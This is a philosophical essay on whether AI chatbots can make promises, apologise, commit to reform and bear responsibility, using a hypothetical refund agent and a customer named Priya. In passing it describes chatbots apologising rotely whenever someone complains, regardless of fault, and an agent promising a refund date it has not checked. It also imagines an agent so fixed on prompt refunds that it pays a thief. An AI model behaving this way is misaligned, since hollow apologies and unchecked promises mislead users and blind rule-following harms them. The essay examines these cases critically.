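### Who owes Priya the money

Andreas Matthias drew attention to "responsibility gaps" in 2004. In one of his examples, which Löhr quotes, an office lift that learns from traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or controlled what the lift would do after learning, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, but it also seems pointless to blame the lift. Critics reply that this is an accident, and that accidents need not be anyone's fault.

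Löhr thinks this reply fails for promises. An accident can happen without a culprit, but it is hard to make sense of a promise if nobody owes it to anyone to keep it. The agent doesn't seem capable of owing Priya anything, and Löhr argues that in some such cases no human being or company made the promise either. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

Most philosophers who have written about this problem try to solve it by treating the chatbot as a proxy. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, and Green and Michel think such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. On the proxy view, the shop made Priya a promise through the chatbot. Löhr accepts this view for simple transactions. If you tell Amazon's assistant Alexa to order chocolate and you get socks, Amazon owes you the apology.

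Löhr rejects the proxy view for assistants that keep learning after they are sold. A future Alexa might come with a warning that it needs about a year to learn its owner's habits. You ask it to turn the oven on at six, but you come home to cold food, and Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong. Amazon has not broken a promise to you about dinner, because it sold you a working product that makes mistakes while it learns. The same is true if the assistant promises to buy you something as soon as it is on sale and then doesn't. Amazon would be at fault only if the mistakes went on for so long that the product was defective.

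This leads Löhr to a dilemma. Either we broaden our idea of responsibility so that it covers some chatbots, or we accept that chatbots don't really make promises and that we have no words for what they do. Löhr prefers to broaden the idea.

Priya's refund is more like the chocolate than the oven. The shop has her money and put the agent in charge of refunds. The agent may still be learning, but so is a trainee clerk, and the shop could hardly keep Priya's €60 just because it hadn't foreseen what the trainee would promise. The second half of the dilemma also seems less serious to me than Löhr suggests. Drivers say a satnav "tells" them to turn left without supposing it owes them the truth. Priya could likewise take the agent's message as a good sign that her money is coming.

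Suppose the shop pays Priya on Monday and apologises. She may still feel that the agent let her down, but our need for someone to blame doesn't show that she is right. As List points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, a hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human is responsible, and this doesn't make the hurricane responsible. Whether Priya has a complaint against the agent depends on what the agent can do.

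### Rote apologies

When Priya complains, the agent writes, "I'm so sorry, Priya. I understand how frustrating this is, and I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that this can only be a rote apology, like the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold. They contrast it with the weightiest kind of apology, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls categorical. Smith lists twelve typical features of such an apology. A clerk who apologised to Priya in this way would admit what had happened, accept the blame, recognise the principle she had broken and feel regret. She would also commit herself to reform, which includes resisting later temptations to do the same thing.

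Smith's list describes an ideal, so a chatbot that falls short of it might still apologise in some lesser way. Magnus and colleagues add an argument about language and another about morality. An apology requires attitudes about oneself. Someone who hears "I am angry" concludes that the *speaker* is angry, but a chatbot writes "I" because its training text was full of other people's first-person sentences. Magnus and colleagues think using the word this way gives the chatbot no beliefs about itself. Apologies also repair relationships, because the injured person can take them as a sign of a change of heart. Magnus and colleagues say chatbots lack the intentions and plans that a change of heart requires. Many also lose all record of a conversation when the user closes the window, and they tend to apologise whenever someone complains, whether or not they did anything wrong. Even if a chatbot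 did better next time, this wouldn't show that it had decided to do better when it apologised.

Magnus and colleagues ask whether people could usefully pretend that a chatbot is sorry. A user who pretends that it makes statements can learn something about the world from them, but a user who pretends that it is sorry normally learns only about an imaginary character. They allow that an apology could be informative if the chatbot apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. They also allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, though they think it would still feel no remorse and take no responsibility.

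This concession weakens the claim that chatbots cannot undertake to change. Suppose the refund agent discovers that it gave Priya a date without checking a long queue of payments. It adds a rule to its memory file to check the queue first, and it follows the rule in later conversations, even when customers press for an earlier date. It has then reformed in a way that a chatbot without memory could not. Its apology might still be rote if the words had nothing to do with the new rule, but an experimenter could test that by seeing whether it also apologises when it changes nothing.

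The argument about apologies also cannot independently show that chatbots are unable to make promises. A commitment to reform is itself something like a promise, so anyone who says that chatbots can't commit to reform has already assumed much of the answer.

### How a company gives its word

The shop has no feelings apart from those of the people in it, yet nobody finds it odd when a shop promises a refund. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains how a group becomes able to commit itself:

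1. *Purposive flexibility.* The group pursues its goals in varied circumstances. People on a beach who form a chain to rescue a child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff.
2. *Individual acquiescence.* Members knowingly play the parts that the group gives them. They may do so unwillingly, like workers whose only alternative is starvation.
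3. *An authorised voice.* Members treat some voice, such as a spokesperson's, as settling what the group thinks and intends.
4. *A constructed voice.* Most groups have no dictator, so the members have to create this voice by some procedure.
5. *A capacity for commitment.* The group can use its voice to commit itself.

Constructing a voice for a group is hard because majority voting can produce contradictions. Suppose three managers have to decide whether Priya is due a refund. She is due one if the kettle is faulty and she reported the fault in time.

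| | Faulty? | Reported in time? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes contradict one another even though each manager's views are consistent. Pettit suggests that the managers compare each new vote with the earlier ones and, if they find a contradiction, discuss which vote to give up. If they keep their first two answers and pay Priya, the shop will hold that both conditions are met, though two of its three managers think otherwise. The shop therefore has to form its own views, which can differ from those of most of its managers.

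According to Pettit, this is why groups can commit themselves. The voice gives the shop its intention rather than reporting one it already had, so the shop can't later claim to have misread its own mind. The shop can also pledge the refund, as Maya pledged her help, because a reputation for keeping its word is worth protecting. Pettit adds that organisations present themselves as aware of their responsibilities and accept that others can sue them if they fail to meet them.

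The refund agent has the flexibility. It has no members to acquiesce, so something else must make its promises take effect. The shop's staff act on the director's announcement that refunds go out on Fridays, but when the agent writes "by Friday", the words may have no effect on the program that makes the payments. A designer could change this by having the payment program carry out every promise the agent writes, unless the customer releases the agent from it. The agent's words would then settle what it does, much as a spokesperson's words settle what a company does.

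### Where the comparison fails

List argues that companies and AI systems raise much the same problems, because both can be agents distinct from any human being. List describes organisations as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

Organisations also have responsibility gaps. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed to fit the harm. Treating the company itself as responsible might have closed the gap. List thinks it is appropriate to hold an entity responsible if it can judge its choices to be right or wrong and act accordingly, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. An ethics committee, for example, can help a company meet the first condition. List sees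 no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet all three, though such a machine would be difficult to build.

Unlike the agent, the shop is made of people, and perhaps it responds to moral reasons only because they do. List's reply is that only the response of the whole matters, and that a machine could produce it by some other mechanism. That may be true of reasoning, but the effect of sanctions is harder to reproduce. If Priya sues the shop or complains to a newspaper, its owners lose money and its managers feel ashamed, so they have a motive to treat the next customer better. If she leaves the agent a one-star review, there may be nobody in it who cares. Butlin and Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, similarly argue that losing credibility can't be bad for chatbots, because they have no interests.

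A sanction might work on a machine without hurting it. Suppose the agent's goal is to resolve complaints, and the shop stops it from offering dates after it has missed too many. The agent then has a reason to keep its promises whether or not it feels anything. But this is the kind of reason that Rosa's fine gave her to save, and an inclinational agent could act on it. A company's members can go beyond fear of sanctions, as when a manager argues that the shop ought to pay Priya because it gave its word, even if nobody would find out that it hadn't paid. A machine with no members would have to think of that reason itself.

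Making sure that Priya gets her money is easier. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives can answer for what they do, with assets or insurance to cover compensation. Where a system can't be responsible, its owner could be strictly liable, which means the owner pays for any harm even if not at fault. A company could then not escape liability by saying that "the algorithm did it". The same rule would work for a kettle refund, although the stakes are low. Priya would be compensated, but that wouldn't show that the agent had bound itself to anything.

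### Keeping a promise when it gets harder

Suppose the shop's card system breaks down on Thursday. One agent keeps retrying the card until Friday has passed, while another sends Priya a bank transfer. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, treats the second agent's behaviour as the mark of commitment. On this proposal, a system is committed to a goal or norm if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards it. This means that when its constraints change, such as its memory, time or information, it changes its methods to do as well as the new constraints allow. It must also take advantage of improvements, so a chess program fails the test if it can suddenly look fifty moves ahead instead of five but keeps its old rule of thumb.

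The experimenter chooses the goal and watches how well the system does, without first having to find out whether the system has beliefs or feelings. The changes must make the goal harder or easier to achieve, which changing the colour of the shop's website would not do.

Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by its bounds, the constraints under which the system stops doing its best. One system is more committed than another if its bounds are a proper subset of the other's, which means that it fails under only some of the constraints that defeat the other. Here are three imaginary refund agents:

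| | Card system fails | Conversation gets very long | A manager discourages refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Copes | Copes | Gives up |
| Agent B | Copes | Gives up | Gives up |
| Agent C | Gives up | Copes | Copes |

A is more committed than B. C can't be ranked against either, because there is no general way to compare different kinds of difficulty.

How we should respond to a failure also depends on its cause. Fleig-Goldstein suggests excusing failures that come from limits an agent could not reasonably have overcome, such as a breakdown of the whole banking network. If the agent could have learned to avoid the failure, such as by checking the payment queue, it is at fault but can be forgiven. If it can't learn even after people point out its mistakes, it is not competent to hold the commitment. For example, some image generators that were asked for a room with no elephant drew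 an elephant, apologised, and then drew another.

One objection is that this view makes commitment too common, since even a stream finds a new way downhill when a rock blocks its path. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that streams might have very weak commitments, and says that a toaster that ordered its own bread would be committed to making toast. On this view, the strength of a commitment and what it is a commitment to are what matter.

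That answer may be good enough for toasters, but promises raise another difficulty, because an agent with a strong enough desire to pay refunds would pass all the same tests. Fleig-Goldstein even counts someone as committed to recycling if they recycle only to win people's trust and mislead them later. The tests are therefore a good measure of whether an agent persists in a course of action, but they don't show whether it has bound itself to that course.

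They could come closer if the goal were keeping promises instead of paying refunds, and if the experimenter adapted Vanberg's comparison between people's own promises and other people's. If the card system failed and the agent repeatedly worked harder to pay a refund it had promised than one the shop's website had promised for the same day, its own promise would probably be affecting its behavior.

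### Answering without feeling

An agent that passed this test might have no experiences. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it could still be a moral agent, which Semler defines roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. For example, knowing what it feels like when a friend breaks a promise may enrich someone's concept of a promise, but she could use the concept correctly without knowing this.

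Carissa Véliz objects that moral agents must feel the pull of reasons and need some experience of pleasure and pain to understand what harm is. Semler replies that people often act on reasons without feeling anything, and that they can understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had, such as being a refugee. Semler admits that the people in these examples are all conscious, so they don't prove that something with no experience could understand morality. But the examples give Véliz more reason to explain why a little experience of pain should make so much difference.

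Semler also imagines a being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. It harms someone, explains why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. The refund agent might similarly explain to Priya why it was wrong to let her count on the money, and offer to cover her overdraft charge. Philosophers who think that responsibility depends on emotion will say that the agent has only imitated someone answering for a promise.

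Moral agency in this sense requires much more than commitment. An agent could be so committed to prompt refunds that it pays a thief who has broken into Priya's account, because the thief asked first and the agent had promised to pay by Friday. A moral agent would have to see that the theft matters, treat it as a reason to stop, and understand that reason well enough to recognise a different fraud later.

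### Respect without welfare

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing, so that others can wrong it, even if nothing can be good or bad for it. The example is Artemis, who might be a robot. She reflects on what to do, forms reasonably accurate and coherent judgements about what is worth doing, and acts on them. She understands her circumstances, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. None of this requires emotion. But Mogensen argues that, on most theories of welfare, nothing can be good for a being that has no emotional response to anything.

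People can still wrong Artemis, because respecting someone's choices matters even when it doesn't make her life go better. For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if eating it would make her healthier. Mogensen also uses David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, who are conscious but have no emotions. It would seem monstrous to kill any number of them just to give a hamster a treat. But Vulcans are conscious, so the example doesn't show that a machine without consciousness would have moral standing. Mogensen leaves open whether a being must be conscious to be autonomous, and whether autonomy gives moral standing only to conscious beings.

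The refund agent could keep every promise it made and still lack this kind of autonomy, for instance if it never asked whether the shop's rules were fair. Artemis could be autonomous without ever committing herself, by deciding each question on its merits as it came up. Priya told the refund agent that she would post the kettle that afternoon. If the agent had moral standing and she never posted it, she might have wronged the agent as well as the shop.
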